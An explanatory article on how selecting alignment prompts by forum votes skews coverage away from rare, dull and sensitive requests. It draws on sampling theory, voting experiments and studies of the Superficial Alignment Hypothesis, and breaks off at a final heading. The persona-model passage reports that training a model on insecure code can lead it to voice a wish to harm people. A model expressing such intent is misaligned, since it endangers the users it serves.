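# Popularity-biased prompt sampling and how language models behave in rare situations

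## How popular content becomes training data for assistants

In popularity-biased prompt sampling, questions with more votes, views or shares are more likely to be chosen for a language model's training data. A language model is a program that predicts text, and a prompt is the question or instruction a user gives it. Companies and research groups turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT by training them further on alignment data, which consists of prompts paired with answers or with judgements about which answers are better.

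Public forums are a convenient source of alignment data because they hold millions of real questions, with answers that readers have already scored for free. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took part of its small training set from the highest-scored questions on the Stack Exchange sites, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) still listed that set as commonly used. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset uses votes on Reddit comments to derive 385,000 comparisons between answers.

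Forum users do not post every question they have, and many of the questions they do post get little attention. People still ask assistants both kinds of questions.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. In this stage it learns most of what it knows about language and the world. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a model straight out of pretraining completes text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

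In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Writing or finding a good answer for every prompt is expensive, so developers also collect preference data, which is cheaper. They show people two or more answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the person only chose it over the others shown.

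Developers can then train a reward model on the preference data to score answers roughly as the human judges would. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the pairs, but *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these methods still need a preferred and a rejected answer for each training prompt.

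All of this starts from a list of prompts, and the mathematics makes the dependence plain. *Select and Improve* (2026), a paper on how training after the pretraining stage works, writes both main objectives as sums over the dataset D. In supervised fine-tuning, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σ log π(y | x), summed over every pair (x, y) in D

The symbol π stands for the model, and π(y | x) is the probability it assigns to the example answer y after the prompt x. In reinforcement learning the dataset holds prompts without answers, and the quantity is

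Σ E[R(x, y)], summed over every prompt x in D

This time the model produces the answer y itself, R is the score for that answer, and E is the average over the answers the model might give. A prompt outside D adds no term to either sum. If 400 of 1,000 prompts concern programming and one concerns a blood disorder, programming supplies 400 terms and the disorder supplies one. Running reinforcement learning for longer produces new answers to the same prompts. Lambert writes that prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics for the model".

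The sums do not determine how the model behaves on everything else. The same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, produce its answers to every prompt, so training on programming questions also shifts its answers about blood disorders. The formulas do not determine whether that shift is an improvement.

Forum votes are only one way prompts get into a dataset. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the preference datasets for the most popular models, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can examine the public, vote-based datasets in detail, but they mostly have to infer what the private ones contain from how the finished models behave.

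### Four meanings of popularity

"Popular" can refer to at least four different measurements, and a dataset builder who selects for one does not automatically get the others.

Votes measure approval among people who saw a post and cared enough to click. A Reddit score, for instance, is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. Views measure exposure, and many viewers never vote. Approval and exposure are hard to separate in practice because people have to see a post before they can upvote it. According to the documentation for the Stanford dataset, earlier comments tend to score higher simply because more people see them.

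Request frequency is how often users make a certain kind of request to an assistant, whether or not anyone else learns of it. The natural evidence for it is a usage log, which records people's conversations with a deployed assistant. Sharing is a user's decision to make a conversation available to others, either by posting it or by giving it to researchers.

Suppose one person asks a forum why people park on driveways and drive on parkways, and another, just diagnosed with a rare clotting disease, wants to know whether her contraceptive pill is still safe. The driveway question gets thousands of votes and views in an afternoon, and readers share it with friends, but hardly anybody needs an assistant to answer it. The pill question might get two votes if she posts it at all, though its views could add up over the years as newly diagnosed patients find it through search engines. Patients with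 the disease may well ask an assistant this question more often than anyone asks about driveways, and few of them would want a stranger to read the conversation. A dataset built on votes would include the driveway question, even though a random sample from a complete usage log would be more likely to include the one about the pill.

Assistants do receive requests of this sort. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare and severe autoimmune clotting disease. His insurer had refused to pay for a therapy his clinician recommended, so he had ChatGPT find studies, trials and case reports and turn them into a literature review for his appeal, which he won in arbitration.

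Request frequency is the measure that matters most to users and the hardest for outsiders to observe. A company can study its own logs, as in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which found that most conversations concern everyday tasks. Independent researchers usually depend on people who agree to share their conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, but all of them come from an opt-in American panel, which people with something to hide may never join.

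Some evidence suggests that volunteered conversations differ from the rest. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteered chats, and classed 14.7% of them as practical guidance, compared with a global figure of 28.8%. The gap may reflect differences between Australians and other users, between volunteers and other Australians, or both.

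### Popular questions and popular answers

A forum has votes on questions and votes on answers, and selecting on one has different effects from selecting on the other.

Choosing questions by popularity determines a dataset's coverage, meaning the share of real request types for which it has at least some examples. If a builder keeps only the thousand top-scoring questions on a medical forum, whole categories of complaint may drop out, and improving the answers won't restore them. Popularity can also be used to choose answers, which determines their style and quality. A builder who draws questions at random and keeps the top-voted answer to each would still cover about as wide a range of subjects as the forum does.

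Votes on answers are not always a good guide to quality either. Zhou and colleagues observe that witty or sarcastic comments on Reddit often get more votes than serious, informative ones, so they picked their Reddit examples by hand. A model that imitated such comments could be flippant on every subject, including those its dataset covers well. Adding rarer questions would not fix this, because the fault would be in the style of the answers.

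Filtering answers by votes also tends to filter questions by popularity, because an answer can collect votes only if people visit the question. If builders try to ensure quality by requiring, say, ten votes on the answer, they will discard many little-visited questions, even if they never look at the questions' own scores.

### Unusual, low-engagement and sensitive requests

The requests that popularity-biased sampling leaves out are of several kinds, and they go missing for different reasons.

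Some requests are rare, such as asking how to restring a particular nineteenth-century zither. Statisticians call the few very common kinds of request the head and the many rare kinds the tail. Any modest sample will miss a good part of the tail, even when the sampling is perfectly fair. The tail as a whole can be large. Google states that 15% of the searches it sees each day are new. Many of those must be new wordings of old questions, so the figure overstates how many searches are new in substance, but it does show that individually rare inputs can add up.

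Other requests are ordinary and dull. Many people need to write a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, but almost nobody upvotes a forum post about one. Such requests may still be among the most common that users make.

Sensitive requests concern things that people tend to keep private or that carry a risk of harm, such as abuse, illness or suicide. These requests can be lost before anyone votes on them, because the person never posts them. Moderators or dataset builders may also remove those that are posted.

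A single request can belong to all of these groups, as the question about the pill probably does. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A bigger random sample picks up more unusual requests, and a lower vote threshold lets in more of the dull ones. Neither helps with a question that nobody dared to post, because its selection probability (the chance that a given prompt passes every filter and enters the dataset) is zero, so the builder has to find another source.

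Sensitive requests are also where private demand and public visibility differ most. *Seeking and Sharing Health Information Online* (De Choudhury, Morris and White, 2014) compared what people look up on search engines with what they write on Twitter. According to Georgia Tech (2014), the researchers assigned a level of stigma to each of 165 medical conditions and gathered more than 174 million web searches and 125 million tweets over 15 months. Cancer was the most common condition in the searches, while headaches were the most common in the tweets. People preferred search engines for serious illness, disability and stigmatized conditions, and used Twitter more for symptoms and for complaints with a harmless explanation. The separation was far from complete, as the researchers also found a surprising amount of sensitive health information in public view. Their data are more than a decade old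 and predate current chatbots, but people still have much the same motive for keeping such information off public pages.

Assistants seem to receive a good deal of this private demand. In the Rutgers University panel, health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, more than any of the other 27 subjects. Including emotional support and any other health content raised the share to 22%. OpenAI reports a lower share, just over 5%, but it counts messages worldwide, while the panel counts conversations in the United States. The panel's political conversations were also more often personal, with 53% about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation and 43% about society at large. A survey for DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) found that a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest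 in that result, but it fits the usage figures.

Whether a request counts as rare depends partly on how finely one sorts requests. Health questions as a group are common, but questions about one particular clotting disease are rare. A dataset sorted by topic can therefore seem to cover health well, with thousands of questions, and still include none from a frightened patient whose illness most doctors have never treated.

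### Whether the omission changes behaviour

A model may still behave well on requests that are missing from its alignment data. It may answer well about clotting disorders, for example, because it was trained on medical text during pretraining and learned from other prompts what a careful answer looks like. Zhou and colleagues propose a strong form of this view, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If they are right, popular questions could teach the format about as well as any others, and gaps in coverage would matter little.

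The hypothesis looks more doubtful when a rare request calls for a different kind of response as well as different facts. Someone who describes a violent partner may need a follow-up question or a helpline number, and the long, self-contained explanation that suits a programming forum would serve them badly. Reward models are another reason for caution. According to the Stanford documentation, a model trained on preferences from one forum will predict poorly on an unrelated one, such as cooking and cars. If the assistant's training includes prompts from an unfamiliar area at all, a reward model that misjudges the answers could make the assistant worse at handling them.

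Leaving some kinds of requests out of alignment data may change how a model responds to them, or the model may generalise from the requests it was trained on. Sampling theory, studies of voting and recommender systems, and audits of datasets help estimate how much is left out. Training experiments that vary the prompts test the effect on behaviour most directly. Tests of finished models and data from deployed assistants show how models treat rare and sensitive requests, but they don't isolate the cause.

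## What sampling theory predicts

How much of real use a filtered dataset misses depends on how common each type of request is and how easily it gets through the filter. Let p(x) be the share of real requests that are of type x, and let s(x) be the selection probability for that type. Its share of the finished dataset is

q(x) = p(x) s(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) s(x) over all types, which is the fraction of all requests that get through. Dividing by Z makes the shares add up to one. If every type passes at the same rate, s cancels out and q equals p. A builder who keeps one request in a million at random therefore gets a small dataset but an unbiased one. Only differences in s between types distort the mix.

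In a dataset built from forum votes, s is the product of a question's chances of getting through posting, moderation and voting. A question with a one-in-ten chance at each stage has a one-in-a-thousand chance overall.

### How often a sample misses a rare request

Suppose 0.2% of real requests come from people whose partner is violent. A random sample of 1,000 prompts will contain two such requests on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.998^1000, or 13.5%, because each draw has a 0.998 chance of being a different kind.

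Now suppose that these requests pass the filter at a tenth of the usual rate. Their share of the dataset, q, drops to about 0.02%, and the chance that 1,000 prompts include none of them rises to about 82%. For a 95% chance of at least one example, the builder needs roughly n = 3/q prompts, from solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05. That is about 1,500 prompts without the filter, 15,000 with it, and 150,000 if the requests pass at a hundredth of the usual rate.

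### Correcting the mix with weights

Importance weighting is an attempt to undo the distortion afterwards, by counting each example in inverse proportion to its selection probability. The weight for type x is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x) = Z / s(x)

To see why this works, let c(x) be the model's error on type x. The average weighted error over the biased dataset is

Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · c(x) = Σ p(x) c(x)

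and the right-hand side is the average error in real use. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, prove this on the condition that every type has some chance of selection. If s(x) is zero, there is no example of type x to put a weight on. The sum on the left skips that type, and the model could do anything at all on it without changing the weighted error. Only outside evidence or assumptions can fill the gap, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, points out.

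Weighting is also unreliable when s is small. Of the filtered 1,000-prompt datasets above, 82% contain no example of a violent partner, so there is nothing to reweight. Most of the others contain exactly one. With a weight of ten, that prompt counts for about 1% of the data, five times the true share. The weighted share is correct on average over many such datasets, but a builder has only one.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and unbalanced datasets, gives the formula as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example. When all weights are equal, the effective size is the actual number of examples. If 999 prompts have a weight of 1 and one prompt has a weight of 100, it falls from 1,000 to about 110. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, which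 is to raise every weight to some power between 0 and 1. This reduces the noise but brings back part of the bias.

Builders also have to estimate s. Cortes and colleagues suggest comparing how often a type appears in the selected data with how often it appears in the full collection. A builder with a complete copy of a forum could do this for votes. The weighted data would then match the mix of questions on the forum but would still lack the questions people never posted.

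Even then, the weights can correct only for differences that the records capture. For example, if two questions are both labelled "blood disorders" but one has more votes because it was easier to answer, weighting by label would not correct for that. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines a similar problem in tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, when evaluators keep only the problems that the model got right. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem removed only 23% of the resulting distortion, and a more flexible version removed 34%.

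Another difficulty is that importance weights influence a large neural network early in training but can lose that influence as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* for deep networks that can fit all their training examples. Roughly, once the network gets every example right, there is little error left for the weights to multiply. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports consistent results on synthetic data and small images. Developers who fine-tune an assistant for only a few passes over the data might stop before the influence fades.

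### Cutting off the tail

A rule such as "keep only the 1,000 most popular types" sets s to zero for all the others. The share of requests this excludes depends on how quickly popularity falls with rank. A common model is Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, under which the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The top m of N types then account for a share H(m)/H(N) of all requests, where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

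With a million types, H(1,000) is about 7.49 and H(1,000,000) is about 14.39, so the top 1,000 types make up about 52% of requests. A dataset limited to those types omits the other 48% of requests, even though the most common omitted type accounts for only about one request in 14,000.

Under the same law, 1,000 prompts cover more of real use if the builder picks one from each of the 1,000 most common types than if they are drawn at random. The random sample would miss types that make up more than 60% of requests, because many of the draws would repeat the most common types, while the truncated dataset would miss 48%. Adding more prompts from the same 1,000 types would not reduce that 48%, but a larger random sample would cover more types. It would overtake the truncated dataset at around 8,000 prompts, and at a million it would miss only about 15% of requests.

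These figures are sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1, the top 1,000 types would account for about 98% of requests, so truncation would exclude few requests. The right exponent for assistants depends partly on how finely requests are sorted, so the 48% is an illustration, not an estimate.

### Estimating what a sample has not seen

Someone with a random sample of requests can estimate the missing mass without knowing p. The missing mass is the probability that the next request will be of a type not in the sample. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It came out of work with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The estimate is the share of sampled requests whose type occurs exactly once in the sample. If 300 of 1,000 prompts are the only ones of their type,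 about 30% of future requests should be of types not yet seen.

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) treats the method as leaving out one prompt at a time and checking whether the remaining 999 include its type. The type is missing from the rest exactly when the prompt was the only one of its type. The left-out prompt is statistically equivalent to a fresh draw, so the fraction of prompts that are the only one of their type estimates the chance that a fresh prompt would be of a new type.

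The estimate comes with a guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error in a sample of N is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

At 95% confidence this allows an error of up to 16 percentage points for 1,000 prompts and 1.6 points for 100,000.

Prompts rarely repeat word for word, so a literal count would treat nearly all of them as unique. Feldman and colleagues show that leaving one out also works when "seen" means "similar to something in the sample", for any definition of similarity chosen in advance. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies the chance that a new item resembles one seen a given number of times, such as exactly once. Yi proves that the worst-case error grows no faster than with exact matches, even when groups of similar items overlap.

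The Good–Turing estimator cannot detect a filter, because it estimates only the probability of types that the sampling process can produce but the sample lacks. In a random sample of 100,000 prompts from the truncated dataset above, even the rarest of the 1,000 types would appear about 13 times on average. Almost nothing would occur only once, so the estimate of the missing mass would be close to zero, although the true figure is 48%. People who count animal populations have the same problem with animals that never enter traps. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) concludes that estimating the total population requires strong assumptions about how catchability varies. Good–Turing is therefore useful on a random sample from a usage log but can be badly misleading on a vote-filtered dataset.

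### When missing requests do no harm

A gap in the data matters only if the model handles the missing requests badly. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs differs between training and use but the right answer to each input stays the same. Choosing questions by popularity is roughly a case of this, since votes affect which questions the model is trained on but not what counts as a good answer.

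Data from adult patients alone are enough to work out a child's dose of a drug if the right dose is proportional to body weight at every age. But if children clear the drug faster, the line fitted to adults gives children the wrong dose, and the adult data would not reveal the error.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of the favourable case. If some setting of the model's parameters gives the right rule everywhere, then ordinary training without weights is as good as any method, up to a constant factor. With n training examples, the error is at most in proportion to

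Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here I_S measures how much the training inputs reveal about the parameters, I_T measures how much performance in use depends on them, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The error grows when users need something that the training inputs barely reveal. If no setting is right everywhere, the model has to be wrong somewhere, and weighting can help by moving the errors to inputs that matter less in use.

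Large modern models can represent almost any rule, which Ge and colleagues argue brings them close to the favourable case. But the theorem also needs training inputs that reveal something about every parameter. In a large network, many parameter settings fit the training prompts equally well but produce different answers to prompts unlike them. For example, the rules "explain everything in one go" and "work out what this person needs" may produce the same answers to popular programming questions but very different answers to someone with a violent partner.

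Prompts from different groups of real users differ enough to affect how well a fine-tuned model answers them. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned pairs of models on WildChat, the public collection of volunteered chats. Both models in a pair had the same starting point and equal amounts of data, but one learned from the population that supplied the test prompts and the other from a different place, user group or earlier period. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the first model's answer in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the populations were different user groups.

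A loss rate does not measure how much worse the losing answers were. The answers in WildChat also came from several OpenAI models, so the populations may have differed in the quality of their example answers as well as in their prompts. If so, covariate shift does not explain the whole effect.

### The case for memorising rare examples

For some data, no general rule covers the rare cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, divides each category into subpopulations, such as the species within "birds", and assumes that a few are common and many are rare. For many of these subpopulations, the learner cannot predict the right label before seeing an example.

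A sample of n items will then contain many subpopulations with a single example. Some of these make up about 1/n of the data, so they will probably come up again, and memorising the example pays off. Others are so rare that memorising gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to tell which is which, so a learner that wants the useful ones has to memorise them all. "Memorise" has a precise meaning here:

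Pr[correct on the example after training with it] − Pr[correct on it after training without it]

The label counts as memorised if this difference is large, say above 0.5. Feldman calculates how much error increases without memorisation, using a sample of 50,000 drawn from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the sample consists of types that appear only once. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, and that best rate is around 15% if there are ten labels.

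Differentially private training provides some supporting evidence. It limits how much any one example can affect the model, which prevents the model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a private model that reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without privacy. Privacy methods can also reduce accuracy in other ways, so errors on rare examples may not explain the whole gap. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

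A model can memorise exceptions and still learn the rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analysed training data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random. Models with enough spare capacity could learn the rule and memorise the random labels, although some of the simpler ones could only do better at one by doing worse at the other.

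Models can sometimes combine rare things that appeared separately in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add three pictured symbols, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each picture separately handled new combinations well, but networks that processed all three together did much worse. If assistants work more like the successful networks, one that learned about a clotting disease and contraceptive pills from separate texts might be able to answer a question about both.

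Feldman and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a formula for the error rate of a model that follows a general rule and memorises the exceptions it has seen. The error rate is the probability that a new request is both unseen and of a type that the rule gets wrong. Suppose the dataset misses 48% of requests, as in the truncation example. If the rule handles 95% of those correctly, the model fails on 2.4% of all requests. If the rule handles only 60% correctly, the model fails on about 19%.

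### The case for alignment as a choice of style

According to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the general rule should rarely fail because there is too little alignment data. Zhou and colleagues infer that a fairly small set of examples should be enough, and they used only 1,000 in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is compatible with much of Feldman's argument, since a model may have memorised examples during pretraining.

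Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and they compare that length with and without access to a pretrained model. If a short program is enough with the model, the model already held most of what the task requires. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, gave strong performance on some of them.

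The score in this definition is an average over inputs. In the earlier example, a program could fail every person with a violent partner and lose only 0.2 percentage points. Low complexity on average is therefore weak evidence about behavior on rare inputs.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that the hypothesis holds for style but much less for reasoning. When models were fine-tuned on growing numbers of examples, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. A model trained on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, and one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the *LIMA* model's answers 84.4% of the time. A judge that rewards polished style could likewise overlook failures on rare requests.

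The evidence on safety supports the hypothesis more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that the shallow part of what alignment adds was enough to make a model safe and non-toxic in the paper's tests, but not enough for it to match the aligned model on mathematics or truthfulness. Avoiding toxic language is easier than judging what a frightened person needs, so the result may not extend to every sensitive request.

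Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a related view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, even though the two seem unrelated. Flippancy learned from sarcastic forum answers could spread in the same way.

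### What each view predicts for rare requests

If Feldman's argument applies to alignment data, a model should do worse on types of request missing from its training data when the right response does not follow from the types it has seen. The first few examples of such a type should greatly improve the model's answers to that type, but improve its other answers very little. Among large datasets of equal size, a random sample of real use should produce a better model than a sample that favours popular prompts, and most of the improvement should be on rare types of request.

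If the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is right, removing rare prompts should change little as long as the remaining examples show a good way of answering. Adding an example of a rare type should help no more than adding one of a common type. Most errors on rare requests should come from gaps in pretraining, such as a disease that hardly any web page describes. If the persona view is also right, changing the answers should usually matter more than changing the questions.

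Both views can be right for different requests. The question about the contraceptive pill mostly calls for facts and a clear explanation, so ordinary prompts may prepare a model well enough to answer it. Coverage of prompts, if it matters at all, should matter most when the right kind of response is unusual, as it may be for someone with a violent partner.

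## What voting experiments and recommender studies found

Votes partly determine a forum question's selection probability, and they depend on the post's quality, how many people see it and how earlier voters voted. Researchers have separated these influences by giving the same songs to several independent audiences and by casting votes at random. Others have studied recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products based on earlier users' choices and also learn from data that favour popular items.

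### The same songs with different audiences

Nobody can check whether a real hit song would still have been a hit if other people had heard it first. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied this question by tracking the popularity of the same songs separately in several groups. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero.

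The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts, so "quality" here means appeal to that audience. In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among people choosing independently. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song of middling quality could rank almost anywhere.

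In one version of the experiment the songs appeared in random positions, and in another the most downloaded songs came first. Success was more unequal and less predictable with the sorted list. The sorted list is also more like a forum, where popular posts usually appear at the top.

The counts may have worked mainly by directing attention. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) cites a later analysis of the same data by Krumme and colleagues, which found that the counts influenced which songs people listened to but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Attention alone can still change how popular a song becomes. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the true popularity of the songs so that the least popular ones looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

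### What a single vote does

Votes can also change people's opinions. In an experiment published in 2013 as *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave new comments on a news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Readers viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*.

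Because the first vote was random, the comments in each group were equally good on average, and any lasting difference between the groups came from that vote. An upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely. Taylor (2013) reports a 25% increase in final scores in a summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. After a random downvote, some readers also voted the comment down and others voted it up to correct the score, and the two reactions cancelled out on average. The fake votes also led more people to vote, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. They concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their minds.

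*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit, where a vote also moves a post up or down the page. For several months in 2013 and 2014, a program picked the newest post every two minutes, randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked its score four days later. A second program did the same for comments. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

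| What received the random vote | Effect of an upvote on the final score | Effect of a downvote on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | No clear net effect |
| Posts on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant effect | −37% |

The results for comments nearly contradict each other, perhaps partly because the two sites ordered comments differently. Muchnik's site listed them by time, so a comment with an unfair downvote stayed where readers could see it, and some of them corrected the score. Reddit sorted comments by score and by default displayed only the top 200, so a downvoted comment could lose the readers who might have upvoted it. The Reddit averages are also noisy because a few posts and comments had enormous scores.

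One random upvote made a Reddit post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, although it raised the average score by only 11%. If a dataset builder keeps only posts with very high scores, early luck may therefore influence the selection more than one would expect from the average effect.

### Posts that hardly anyone sees

Most of these experiments concern posts that found some readers, but many posts never do. In 2013 Eric Gilbert studied r/pics, Reddit's picture-sharing community, and found that users had ignored about 52% of the popular links the first time somebody posted them. Dull content can't have been the reason, because the same links later did extremely well, as Olson (2015) points out in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*. Olson then looked at Reddit as a whole and found that more than half of all posts get no attention. According to Nieman Lab, Gilbert's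 possible explanations included the time of day, the wording of the title and how well the poster knew Reddit's many communities.

Stoddard found a natural experiment on Hacker News, a link-sharing site about programming and technology. An article enters the site's main ranking once it has enough votes, and the ranking shows 30 articles to a page. Stoddard selected articles that entered with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. They were about equally promising, and the page they landed on depended on what else people had posted that day. The median final score was 35 for articles that started on the first page, 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

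Timing matters partly because these sites push older posts down to make room for new ones. In 2014 Reddit ranked the posts within a community by

log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age / 750

with age in minutes. A post therefore needed ten times the score of one submitted 12.5 hours later to rank level with it. A question that had found no readers by the evening was unlikely to find them the next day, unless somebody reached it through a search engine.

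Good pictures and videos often get a second chance because other people post them again. Stoddard looked at videos submitted to Reddit in 2012 that became popular there. Among those with more than a million views on YouTube, 41% needed more than one submission, compared with 24% of the less-watched videos. Videos with over a million views were submitted 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. Reposting therefore helps most with things that are already popular elsewhere. If nobody notices a patient's question about whether her pill is safe, strangers are unlikely to post it again.

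Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager at the time, was not very troubled by Gilbert's result. He told Nieman Lab that "the primary thing is the user. Not the submitter". That is a sensible priority for a site that entertains readers, who lose little if a good picture has to be posted three times before it becomes popular. But when a post asks for help, the submitter is the person who needs the answer.

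### How much of a score is quality

Stoddard also estimated how posts would have scored if every post had been shown to the same number of people, with no scores on display. The estimates come from a model of how many votes a post gets in each ten-minute period, which on average is

exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log(score))

Here "position" is the effect of the post's place on the page, "quality" is a fixed number for each post, and a and b measure the effects of age and of the visible score. Because posts move up and down during the day, the model can separate quality from position by comparing one post's votes in different places and different posts' votes in the same place. When Stoddard fitted it to the eight worlds of the music experiment, it very accurately predicted the pattern of downloads among people who saw no counts.

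Stoddard found a rank correlation between posts' estimated quality and their actual scores of 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores ranked posts exactly by quality, and 0 would mean no relation. The squared correlation gives a rough share of the variation in rank associated with quality, which is 64% on Hacker News and 29% in Reddit's world news community. The rest comes from exposure, timing, herding and errors in the estimates. These shares may be somewhat too high because Stoddard had to estimate quality from the same votes that made up the scores.

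They also leave out the posts that got little attention. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. In r/pics, only a quarter of the pictures ever reached the top 100. In a shorter version of the paper, Stoddard describes popularity as a two-stage process in which many posts fade from view early regardless of quality, and among those that get a reasonable amount of attention, the better ones usually score higher.

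A high score is thus fairly good evidence that voters like a post, but a low score is only weak evidence that they would not have liked it. A builder who keeps only high-scoring questions will include few that voters dislike but lose many that they would have liked. Gilbert's figure suggests the loss could be large, since about half of those popular pictures would never have become popular if people had posted each one only once.

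### What voters reward

"Quality" in all this work means whatever voters like, which may not be what a person asking for help needs. In *Too Good to Be Real* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues compared the features of successful answers on real sites with those that language models add when they try to write successful answers. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Quora, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. To remove differences in how many people had seen each question, they ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, then sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

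The researchers also had models from four families (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama) write answers aimed at each level. Another language model scored the answers for logic, emotion and expression, and its scores closely matched human raters' scores on a sample of 100 questions.

When the models aimed for more engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable phrasing, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A prediction rule learned from the models' answers put real answers in the correct one of the four levels 24% to 26% of the time, about as often as guessing.

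These are correlations, and ranking answers within a question does not remove the advantage of answering early. The questions in the collection also averaged about six million views each, so the results may not apply to obscure ones. The results are still a reason to worry about using votes to choose example answers. Someone who asks whether a drug is safe with her clotting disease needs the reasoning spelled out, which is the feature voters seem to reward least.

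### Ratings that users choose to give

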